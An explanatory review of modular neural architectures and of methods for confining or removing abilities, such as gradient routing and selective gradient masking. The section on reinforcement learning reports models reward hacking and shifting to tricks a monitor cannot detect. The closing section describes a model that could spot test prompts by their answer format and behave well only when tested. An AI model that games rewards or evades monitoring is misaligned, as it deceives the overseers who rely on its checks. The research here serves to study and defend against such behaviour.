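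According to Ge and colleagues, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, also found in a 2025 analysis that a plain Transformer performs similarly to HRM. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) cites evidence that performance may come mainly from deep supervision and repeated refinement of the answer.

Training a new model without a separate slow module tests whether a network needs the division to perform well, but it doesn't show what the slow module does in a network that has one. Deleting the slow module from a trained HRM is a different test, and the resulting failure would not be evidence that the module plans. The output layer uses only the slow module's state, so the model could not answer at all without it, whether or not the module plans.

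Ge and colleagues also found that HRM can solve some difficult Sudokus in as few as two to four passes, whereas people fill in the grid step by step. They ask whether the model is really recurrent or works more like a very deep feed-forward network. But each pass updates both modules several times, so the model could still be planning within a pass.

### One network for both jobs

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, does without separate modules. As Es'kin and Smorkalov describe it, a single two-layer network $f$ performs every update. It keeps two states, but they have humbler roles than a plan and its execution: $y$ is the current answer, and $z$ holds working notes. In one cycle, the network updates its notes six times and then its answer once:

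$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

A pass consists of three such cycles. The network receives the puzzle $x$ only when it updates its notes, so it can distinguish the two jobs by whether $x$ is present.

TRM has a single set of parameters and therefore only one module, so the roles belong to its states. Its names for these roles also fit the training better than HRM's do. After each pass, an output layer decodes $y$ and the loss compares the result with the correct answer, so $y$ has its own training signal. Training doesn't specify what $z$ should contain, as long as it helps improve the answer. In HRM, $z_H$ is in the same position as $y$, so "current answer" describes it at least as well as "plan".

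On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, the TRM reached 87.4 per cent with five million parameters, while the HRM reached 55.0 per cent with 27 million. Sharing one network may not explain the improvement, because the TRM also has fewer layers, receives corrections through more of its updates, and uses a running average of its weights to reduce overfitting. Still, a model can do well on this task without a separate planner.

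### Four experts and their brain networks

HRM's designers relied on timing and wiring to separate the modules. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) used labelled examples as well. Its model, MiCRo, starts from an ordinary trained language model and makes four copies of each of its layers. Each copy is an expert with its own attention and feed-forward network, and a router in every layer sends each token to one of the four.

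| Expert | Brain network it imitates | Curated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | No set of its own |
| Logic | Multiple demand network, active in difficult tasks | 1,027 on mathematics, logic and physics |
| Social | Theory of mind network, active in reasoning about others' beliefs | 1,028 on emotions, beliefs and indirect speech |
| World | Default mode network, active in memory and imagination | 1,000 on facts, space, time and cause |

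AlKhamissi and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions to these examples, most of them written by OpenAI's model o1. Another model, GPT-4o, then assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. The language expert's material therefore comes from sentences within the other three sets. Training has three stages:

1. Each token passes through the expert named in its sentence's label, and the experts learn to predict the next token.
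2. The experts stay fixed while the routers learn, from the same text but without the labels, which experts to use.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 general examples, again without labels.

The last stage has about 300 times as many examples as the curated set, so it could easily have undone the division. In the one-billion-parameter version, the router's choices on test questions hardly changed during this stage. But the experts' computations can change while routing stays the same, as the comparison of saved versions of OLMoE showed, so stable routing alone doesn't prove that the experts kept their functions.

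The test questions also favoured the expected result. GPT-5 wrote them from the same descriptions of the brain networks that GPT-4o had used for its labels. A router that had learned to recognise the kind of text GPT-4o labelled "social" would do well on them, whether or not those labels matched what the brain network does.

A more independent test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for other purposes. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7. Higher ratings for places and physical objects made the world expert more likely, and higher ratings for grammar made the language expert more likely, mainly in the early layers. None of the ratings tested the logic expert.

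### What removing each expert does

AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed one expert at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems, dropped sharply without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. Removing the language expert caused large drops on nearly every test. On two broader tests, MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

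The paper presents these effects in charts without exact figures, but the intact models' scores limit how large the effects can be. The one-billion-parameter model solved only 4.6 per cent of the MATH problems, so no removal could lower its score by more than 4.6 points. GSM8K is more informative because the same model scored 34.7 per cent and the three-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 per cent.

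The contrast between the logic and social experts is evidence of a division of function, since the two have the same architecture and size. But part of the contrast follows from routing. The router sends most mathematical tokens to the logic expert, and removing an expert that handles most of the tokens will usually do more harm than removing one that handles few. A fairer control would remove a different expert that handles as many tokens, or remove the logic expert only on another kind of text whose tokens are routed to it as often.

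The other half of a double dissociation is also missing: a test of social reasoning on which the model does worse without the social expert but not without the logic expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the social expert as the least relevant one for their main tests and illustrate its role with sample replies. When they switched it off, the model's answers to personal questions became more analytical and less empathetic. These examples suggest a role but can't measure how selective it is.

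The language expert may also do something more general than its name suggests. It processes much of the text in the early layers, on any subject, and removing it harms performance on nearly everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the brain's language network is also active early for almost all verbal input. But an expert that did the early processing of all text, whether or not that processing was linguistic, would produce the same result on these tests. In people, damage to the language network can leave mathematical ability intact, whereas MiCRo depends on its language expert for mathematics, perhaps because its mathematics problems are written in words.

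### Where the names fit less well

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a *localizer*, a test that compares brain activity during two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied localizers for language, difficult reasoning and theory of mind to MiCRo. For each, they selected the 10 per cent of units in the whole model that responded most selectively and counted how many belonged to each expert.

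The localizer for difficult reasoning mostly selected units in the logic expert, as intended. The language localizer selected the language expert's units in early layers but the world expert's in later ones. The theory-of-mind localizer was worse at picking out the social expert, although it improved in the larger model. It had only ten pairs of stories, compared with 240 pairs of items for language and 100 for difficult reasoning, so the weak result may be due to the test.

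The architecture mattered as much as the labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues also built versions with ordinary MoE layers, where the four experts have separate feed-forward networks but share attention. With the same three stages of training, a one-billion-parameter Llama-based version specialised as planned, but a three-billion-parameter version did not. In another family of models, two small versions specialised partially and often sent text to the language expert regardless of subject, while a 1.7-billion-parameter version did not specialise. All these versions used the same names, brain networks and curated examples.

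### Do the roles improve performance?

For comparison, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two more models on the same data. One was an ordinary undivided model, and the other had four experts like MiCRo's but no staged training to give them roles. The table shows each model's average score across GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and BBH.

| Base model | Undivided | Four experts without roles | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
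| SmolLM2-135M | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.1 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

In the two Llama models, splitting the network into experts without roles lowered the average score by more than three points. Giving the experts roles recovered most of the loss in the smaller model and about half in the larger one, so the undivided models still did slightly better. After further training on human preferences, however, the one-billion-parameter MiCRo averaged 26.8 and its undivided counterpart 25.4.

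MiCRo scored higher still when the researchers removed an unhelpful expert. On MMLU and BBH, however, they reported the best result from removing either no expert or one for each group of questions. Picking the best of several results on the same questions tends to produce a gain by chance, so the higher scores on these benchmarks are weaker evidence that the removed experts lowered the score.

The comparison also can't show whether brain networks are a good source of roles. Testing this would require a model with four experts and equally careful staged training, but with the curated examples divided differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method would work for other divisions, such as technical fields or natural languages. If a model with a different division performed equally well, the gain would come from having clear roles, whatever their origin.

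The one-billion-parameter MiCRo behaved more like people than either comparison model did on CogBench, which compares a model's choices in psychological experiments with those of people. But CogBench measures the behaviour of the whole model, which could become more like that of people without any module working like the matching part of the brain.

### A similar division without designed modules

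Ordinary language models may develop some of this division by themselves. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models that had no modules for different kinds of thinking. The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. The study used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

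Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. A neuron's score is

$$a = \left(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the alternative one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and each extra unit of activation raises $M$ by 0.2. Its score is then 0.4, the estimated loss in $M$ if its activation came from the other problem.

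For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. On average, the selected neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains. A clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks by this overlap, without being given the domain labels, largely reproduced the four domains.

Even within a domain, most of the selected neurons differ from one task to the next, so a domain looks more like a group of partly overlapping sets than a single block. The domains aren't completely separate either, because they overlap more than random sets of this size would, which is by no more than about 0.1 per cent.

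Han and colleagues then tested the neurons directly. They took the neurons selected for one task and, during a different task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in per cent.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
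| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally would lower it to 19.1, still far above the effect on other domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results.

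The separation is clearest for language and formal reasoning. For physical and social reasoning, the average effect on other domains is about a quarter of the effect on the neurons' own domain. In the extreme case where the physical neurons' entire effect on other domains fell on the nine social tasks, accuracy on those tasks would drop by about 17 per cent, slightly more than on the physical tasks. A selectivity ratio based on the worst-affected domain would therefore be a better test.

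### Reasoning or shared vocabulary?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects instead of performing different kinds of reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can't solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. It is an imperfect control because it differs from the newer models in many other ways, including how well it represents the meaning of a text. Han and colleagues also accounted directly for how similar the prompts were, and the overlap between neurons still contained information about the domains.

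The form of the answer could also affect a neuron's score. A neuron that helps the model write "101" instead of "102" could score highly on any task with numerical answers, including many of the arithmetic and code tasks, even if it does none of the calculation. But a neuron that makes every number more likely would score near zero, because its activation would be about the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

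These results seem to conflict with the Command A+ experiments, in which removing the experts for mathematics or code failed a strict test of selectivity. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped abilities. Salomone and colleagues treated mathematics and code as separate, so harm to one from removing the other counted against selectivity. Han and colleagues put both under formal reasoning, so neurons shared by the two count towards selectivity. Han and colleagues also changed only 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the feed-forward networks, while each group in Command A+ contained an eighth of the routed experts.

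*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that neurons with similar functions were concentrated in certain experts. This was true both of models built with experts and of ordinary models whose feed-forward layers the researchers divided into experts after training. The functions of the experts were largely stable after about 15 per cent of training, while those of individual neurons took until about 75 per cent to stabilise.

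Biologists sometimes explain specialised brain regions by the energy needed to activate neurons. A language model's loss does not penalise energy use, so Han and colleagues infer that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the model runs and while it learns. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues were also concerned about interference during learning, but they deliberately built separate experts to reduce it. Han and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiments measured how separate the neurons were and did not test why.

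### Designed and emergent boundaries

If ordinary models already separate kinds of reasoning, that separation does not require MiCRo's brain-inspired design. MiCRo's experts begin as copies of an ordinary model, so they may have inherited some of the separation, although Han and colleagues tested much larger models. The design's practical advantage is that users know where the division is, so they can switch off the logic expert without first searching the network for the relevant neurons.

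The boundaries between functions also differ. In MiCRo's curated data, AlKhamissi and colleagues assigned physics questions to the logic expert, and questions on physical common sense and spatial reasoning to the world expert. Han and colleagues found that physical reasoning has its own neurons, largely separate from those for formal reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention evidence that the brain has a distinct network for intuitive physics, and suggest adding a fifth expert for it. A designer who copies the brain therefore still has to decide which networks to copy and which examples belong to each.

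Some brain-inspired designs don't specify which subject each module should handle. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) concerns the routes that inputs take through experts of unequal size. Larger experts do more computation, which may encourage a router to send them hard inputs and send easy ones to smaller experts. But the difference in size doesn't assign any expert a subject such as language or social reasoning.

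In ZenBrain (2026), removing the layer called working memory made no measurable difference. The layer may have been idle, other layers may have done its job, or the tests may not have required working memory. Testing the system on tasks that require holding information briefly, and removing other layers together with this one, would help tell these explanations apart.

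## What makes a module keep its assigned role?

A module's name and wiring do little to keep it in its assigned role. Labelled examples, as in neural module networks and the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, help only with what the labels cover. Designers can also try to maintain a division of labour throughout training by restricting which experts a text may use, which data each expert sees, which parameters an example may change, or how similar the experts' internal states may become.

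### One pool of experts for each document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses the boundaries between documents to get an expert for each subject. A web page about kidney disease rarely turns into one about tax law, so two tokens from the same document probably share a subject, even if nobody knows which one. The more obvious method is to label every training text by subject and route it by its label, but labeling a trillion tokens is expensive, many texts fit several subjects, and a fixed list can't cover subjects that users bring later.

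In an ordinary MoE layer, each token picks its own experts. In EMO, the router first picks a pool for the whole document. If $p_t(i)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ at token $t$, and the document has $T$ tokens, the pool consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average

$$\bar{p}(i) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i)$$

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities, and selects each token's experts from the pool. For example, a document might have two tokens, with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token.

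| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kidney" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The pool is experts 1 and 2, so the word "the", which would have gone to expert 4, now goes to expert 2. One expert can no longer handle "the" for every document, so the experts in each pool have to learn common words as well as the subject.

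This rule conflicts with load balancing over only a few documents at a time, which Lasy and colleagues argued splits subjects up. Wang, Bhagia and Min computed the balance over many more documents, so different documents could use different experts. They also drew the pool size at random for each document. In a smaller trial with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6 on the MMLU exam with its best 32 experts and 33.6 with all 128.

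The team trained the main EMO model, which has 14 billion parameters with one billion active, on a trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. For each subject area in MMLU, they used sample questions to find the experts with the highest average router probability, kept those and deleted the rest. EMO lost about one point with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points. It had scored only 42.4 with all its experts, so the 15-point loss left it close to the 25 expected from guessing. This is probably because the neurons for a subject span multiple experts in ordinary models, as Zhou and colleagues found.

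EMO's routing also follows subjects more closely than the ordinary model's. The researchers compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web document. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of kinds scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. This is better evidence than the finding that tokens from one EMO document fall into the same cluster, because the training rule directly encourages that clustering.

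All these subset tests keep a group of experts and measure whether it is enough for a subject. None of them removes the group to check whether the other experts could handle the subject without it. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that operators could switch off the experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge, but confirming that this works would require a removal test. The remaining experts might still handle the subject, because several pools may have learned it and one shared expert processes every token.

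They say the full model matches the ordinary one. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU and between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower on the other four benchmarks, so the rule may slightly reduce performance. The rule also has to apply from early on. When they added it only for the last 50 billion tokens, the model scored 35.4 on MMLU using an eighth of its experts, compared with 39.9 when the rule applied throughout.

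### Experts trained apart and then joined

Training each expert on its own corpus gives it a speciality before it is combined with the others. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The mathematics training raised that copy's score on the school problems of GSM8K from 14.7 to 39.5 but lowered its score on a trivia test from 58.5 to 37.1. The researchers then combined the three copies and the original into one model, keeping their feed-forward layers as separate experts and averaging all the other weights, and trained it on all the data.

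The router did not keep the experts to their assigned subjects. Without load balancing, it relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, it used the code expert most for both code and mathematics. School problems went mostly to the code expert and the original model, while the harder problems in the MATH collection went more often to the mathematics expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that school problems need common sense and simple arithmetic more than advanced mathematics.

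Freezing the experts during this joint stage hardly changed the scores. An expert can therefore keep everything it learned and still stop receiving the inputs it trained for, because the router determines its inputs. The researchers conclude that specialisation "partially remains". Specialisation also improved performance only slightly. The combined model averaged 47.9, compared with 47.3 for a model that used slightly more computation and whose four experts had started as identical copies.

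Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, leave out the joint stage because they designed their model for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation receives a public model with seven billion parameters and adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public model's feed-forward layers. It trains only this expert and its row in the router matrix. Joining the experts then means placing them side by side and stacking their rows. Training each new expert beside the frozen public one lets the experts work together once joined. In a version with four experts, training them without the public expert lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8, and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3.

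Once the experts were joined, the router tended to choose the matching expert for each kind of text, often together with the public one. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Removing an expert is the right kind of test, but news was an easy case because the public model alone had scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model 80.7, so the score had little room to fall. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more informative, since the full model scored 48.5 on mathematics and the public model only 8.2.

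Removing an expert also removes data more effectively than it removes an ability. No other expert has trained on its corpus, so deleting the expert and its row in the router deletes what the model learned from that corpus. The deletion is slightly less complete if the router was tuned after joining, an optional step, because the remaining rows have then adjusted to the deleted expert. But the mathematics expert by itself scored 15.8 on programming tests, compared with 21.0 for the code expert and 1.1 for the public model, so a model without its code expert could probably still write some programs.

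Separation can lower performance when data are plentiful. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 with four experts. An MoE model trained on the pooled data averaged 46.3 with the same computation, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation, which covered all of it.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the idea to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, where skills are less confined to a single expert. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the layers it shared with other experts stayed frozen, and 46.4 when they could change. The method then averages these shared layers across all the experts, so part of the skill probably ends up outside the expert and would remain if the expert were removed.

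Training an expert only on its own subject doesn't always give the best results on that subject. An expert trained only on mathematical examples scored 33.6 on mathematics and averaged 25.8 over all tests. Mixing in general examples raised these scores to 41.9 and 36.8. The same change lowered the code expert's score on code by less than a point.

### Choosing which parameters an example may change

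Gradient routing keeps one network and one stream of data but controls where each example leaves its mark. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a way to confine a chosen ability to a chosen region. In its simplest form, an example $z$ changes the parameters $\theta_j$ of region $j$ by

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \, m_j(z) \, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

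where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, and the mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the example may change the region and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps to produce the output. Only the correction is selective.

Suppose a network has to output 1 whenever a text is about viruses. Its output is $a + b$, where $a$ belongs to the main network and $b$ to a removable module, and both start at 0. Training uses the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2$ and a step size of 0.5. On the first example, $1 - a - b$ is 1, so ordinary training would move both numbers to 0.5. If the example has the label "virology", the mask for $a$ is 0, so $a$ stays at 0 and only $b$ moves to 0.5. Two more labelled examples bring $b$ to 0.875.

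Now suppose the next text about viruses has no label, so it can change both numbers. The error is only 0.125, and each number moves by 0.0625. This brings the output to exactly 1, so further texts of this kind change nothing. Deleting the module leaves an output of 0.0625, which represents almost no knowledge of viruses. If the developers had instead filtered out the labelled texts, one unlabelled text would have moved $a$ to 0.5, and a few more would have brought it close to 1.

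This is the core of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Labelled examples build features in the chosen region. Those features then help to predict related unlabelled examples, which reduces the error and leaves less for other regions to learn. The example favours absorption because the labelled texts come first. If labelled and unlabelled texts alternate and the steps are small, $b$ changes on every text and $a$ only on every second one, so $a$ ends at 1/3. Real networks may do better, because a feature that already exists can attract further learning, as a heavily used expert does in collapse.

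Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption in a model with 303 million parameters. They let predictions of the word "California" change only the weights that write to one dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the weight updates for any of these words.

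They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than data filtering did. An older method, DEMix, gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only that expert. It failed unless every story had a label, because its forest expert didn't process the unlabelled forest stories and so couldn't absorb them. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

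The damage to other abilities was larger in a model with 700 million parameters, where the team routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and 1.94 on general web text, so the region was not selective at all and clearly supported much more than virology. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The remaining harm was 0.182 nats on virology and 0.032 on general text, a selectivity ratio of 0.18, so the virology knowledge was harder to restore than general ability.

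### Removal and relearning with missing labels

Researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic developed a stricter version. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call it selective gradient masking. The original method blocks corrections at the outputs of certain layers, which still lets labelled examples change some weights outside the chosen region. The new one blocks the corrections to the weights themselves, in every layer. It also trains the rest of the network to work alone:

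| Training text | Removable part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | learns | active, but does not learn |
| No label | learns | learns |
| Labelled as ordinary | switched off | learns |

The first test used a model with 64 million parameters and stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by working out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the removal. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens. Dividing that by the number of unlabelled tokens gives a leakage of about 0.007, compared with 1 by definition for data filtering. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from eight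 to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring the corrections that each text would cause without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text mostly changed the removable part. But both languages caused corrections of similar size in the rest of the network, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the corrections matters as well as their size.

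In the second test, a model with 254 million parameters was trained on English Wikipedia, and the target was biology. The labels applied to whole articles, so plenty of biology remained in articles about medicine or chemistry. At any loss on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than both a model trained without biology articles and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environment. Masking slowed learning on general subjects by about 5 or 6 per cent.

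The team then retrained each model on biology until it matched an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

The slow relearning suggests that the knowledge was absent from the remaining weights, not just suppressed. But some of the delay could come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss, its later relearning matched that of the model trained without biology articles. So masking is about as robust as filtering here.

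In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to models with up to five billion parameters. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a core network that is always active. They report results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. When every text was labelled, deleting modules from one model gave nearly the same ratios as training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects, and used a fifth of the training compute.

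Gradient routing's advantage appeared when only half the training data had labels. The ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with gradient routing, compared with 0.85 for either filtering or separate small adapters added to a frozen core. The adapters had done as well as gradient routing when all the data was labeled. A ratio of zero isn't attainable in practice, because general skill with language helps on every subject, so 0.60 is a better removal than it may seem. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen.

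Relearning again recovered only part of the removed knowledge, but the test was mild because it used about half a million tokens, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Roland and colleagues did only one run at each of the two largest model sizes and had to explain away an unusual result at five billion parameters. They attribute the success with missing labels to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

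### Removal that works without clear absorption

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest models so far, and its removable module is meant to hold bad behaviour. That behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning finds ways to collect rewards without doing the task. The researchers used a monitor that recognises only some reward hacks. They added two small modules to every layer of a trained model, let flagged attempts change only one of them, and deleted that one after the reinforcement learning.

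They tested this on arithmetic puzzles with an eight-billion-parameter model and a monitor that could recognise one of three cheating tricks. When they penalised the model for flagged attempts, it stopped using that trick and used another in about 26 per cent of its answers. With gradient routing, it used the recognisable trick in up to 38 per cent of its answers, but deleting the module removed almost all cheating. The remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained without routing, deleting the same module left cheating at about 22 per cent, so routing caused most of the effect.

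This success is not evidence of absorption, because the unrecognised tricks never became common during training. The recognisable trick already earned the full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find others. In some smaller experiments, unrecognised tricks did appear throughout training, and removal still worked. Ward and colleagues separate two explanations for this that Cloud and colleagues combine. The removable module may make the tricks so likely that they cause only small corrections anywhere, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. Or a larger share of each correction may go to the removable module. In small experiments, Ward and colleagues found what they call weak evidence for the second effect, and did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

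The method can also delete too much. Training on successful honest attempts changes both modules, so some of the ability the developers want may end up in the one they delete. To prevent this, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with that module switched off. Without this extra training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six small environments. In the arithmetic puzzles, the extra training made no significant difference.

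They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on records of programming work, half of which involved cheating. The resulting model never cheated on 99 new tasks when explicitly told to, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, models trained with nearly all the methods rarely cheated, and a version without routing solved more tasks. Each result comes from a single training run.

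### Keeping the experts' representations apart

Some models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, assign roles to their expert modules based on how the inputs relate. One expert handles information found in only one input, another handles information the inputs share (redundancy), and a third handles information that appears only when the inputs are combined (synergy). These roles can still overlap if the experts represent the inputs in similar ways. Penalizing this similarity during training made the models' explanations more faithful on several benchmarks without hurting task performance.

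An explanation is "faithful" here if it marks the parts of an input that matter, so that removing them changes the prediction and keeping only them preserves it. The result therefore shows that the best explanations required more than semantic roles, but it doesn't show that the synergy expert came to handle synergy. The penalty also improved explanations in an ordinary sparse MoE model, whose experts have no such roles, which suggests that the benefit comes from separation in general. But experts with very different internal states can still share information, as the units did under concept whitening.

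### Which methods fix a role?

The methods differ in how much they settle in advance and how much they leave to training.

| Method | Holds by design | Depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| EMO | In training, each document uses one pool of experts per layer | Which subjects a pool serves, and whether other experts learn them too |
| FlexOlmo | No expert learns from another's private corpus | Which expert the router chooses, and which abilities overlap |
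| Branch-Train-MiX | Each expert starts from its own corpus | Everything after joint training |
| Selective gradient masking | Labelled target texts never change the protected weights | Where unlabelled texts settle, and what else the removable part learns |
| Penalty on similarity | Nothing | How different the experts become, and in what respect |

EMO and the similarity penalty make some specialisation likely without assigning roles to particular experts. EMO's developers find out afterwards which experts serve a subject. Training each expert on a separate corpus does assign it a subject, but joint training can undo that match, as it did for mathematics in Branch-Train-MiX. FlexOlmo avoids that risk by never training the experts together.

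Selective gradient masking comes closest to fixing a module's role, but it directly enforces only part of it. A virology module should know virology and do nothing else, and the rest of the network should not know virology. The masks keep labelled virology texts from changing the rest of the network, though Roland and colleagues relax this protection to improve performance. In their main experiment, labelled texts changed the rest of the network as well as the module half the time. The masks don't stop the module from learning other things, since unlabelled text of every kind may change it. Switching the module off for some ordinary text helps, because the network then has to learn to do without it.

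Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Another problem is that no mask can fully separate subjects that overlap. If general biology texts already cover a good part of virology, the core network will learn that part from them, even though nobody would label them as virology. Removing it would mean removing some general biology too.

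## Can a safety argument rest on what a module was built to do?

Imagine a company that wants an AI system to control the valves in a chemical plant. Its engineers have added a safety module whose job is to block dangerous settings, and they argue as follows:

1. We built module M to do F, which is to block every dangerous setting.
2. If M does F, harm H, an explosion caused by a bad setting, cannot occur.
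3. So H will not occur.

The second step may be perfectly sound, but it only describes what would happen if M did its job, and the first step reports only what the engineers intended. The argument needs a further premise, that the trained module does F on the inputs that matter. If $X_H$ is the set of inputs on which a failure could lead to harm, and $M_\theta$ is the module with its trained weights $\theta$, the missing premise is

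$$M_\theta(x) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X_H$$

A good average score doesn't establish this. If one setting in 10,000 is dangerous, a module that never blocks anything is right 99.99 per cent of the time and wrong on every input in $X_H$.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the weights

A structural guarantee supports a definite conclusion, but usually a narrower one than a safety argument needs.

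| Structural guarantee | What follows | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| A module has no connection to the camera | It never receives the image directly | No other module passes on what the image shows |
| The developers deleted an expert's parameters | This copy of the model can't run that expert | The remaining experts lack the ability |
| A hand-written rule closes a valve above 80 degrees | The rule sends the command whenever the reading exceeds 80 | The reading is right and the valve obeys |
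| The system keeps no memory between questions | Nothing stored from earlier questions affects the answer | The question itself doesn't reveal what came before |

The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on how the temperature is measured. Engineers can calibrate a thermometer and add a second one. But if a neural network estimates the temperature from video, the rule is only as good as that network, and the safety argument again needs evidence that the network learned to estimate temperature.

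A guarantee that a module does not receive certain information directly can also be true but almost useless, because the information may arrive by another route. The slow module of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does not receive the puzzle directly, yet its state holds the solution because the fast module passes on the necessary information. Similarly, developers who worry that a model will behave well only during tests might remove every label that marks a prompt as a test. If half of all prompts are tests, and 95 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of real prompts ask for a single letter as the answer, the model can still use the answer format to classify 95 per cent of prompts correctly.

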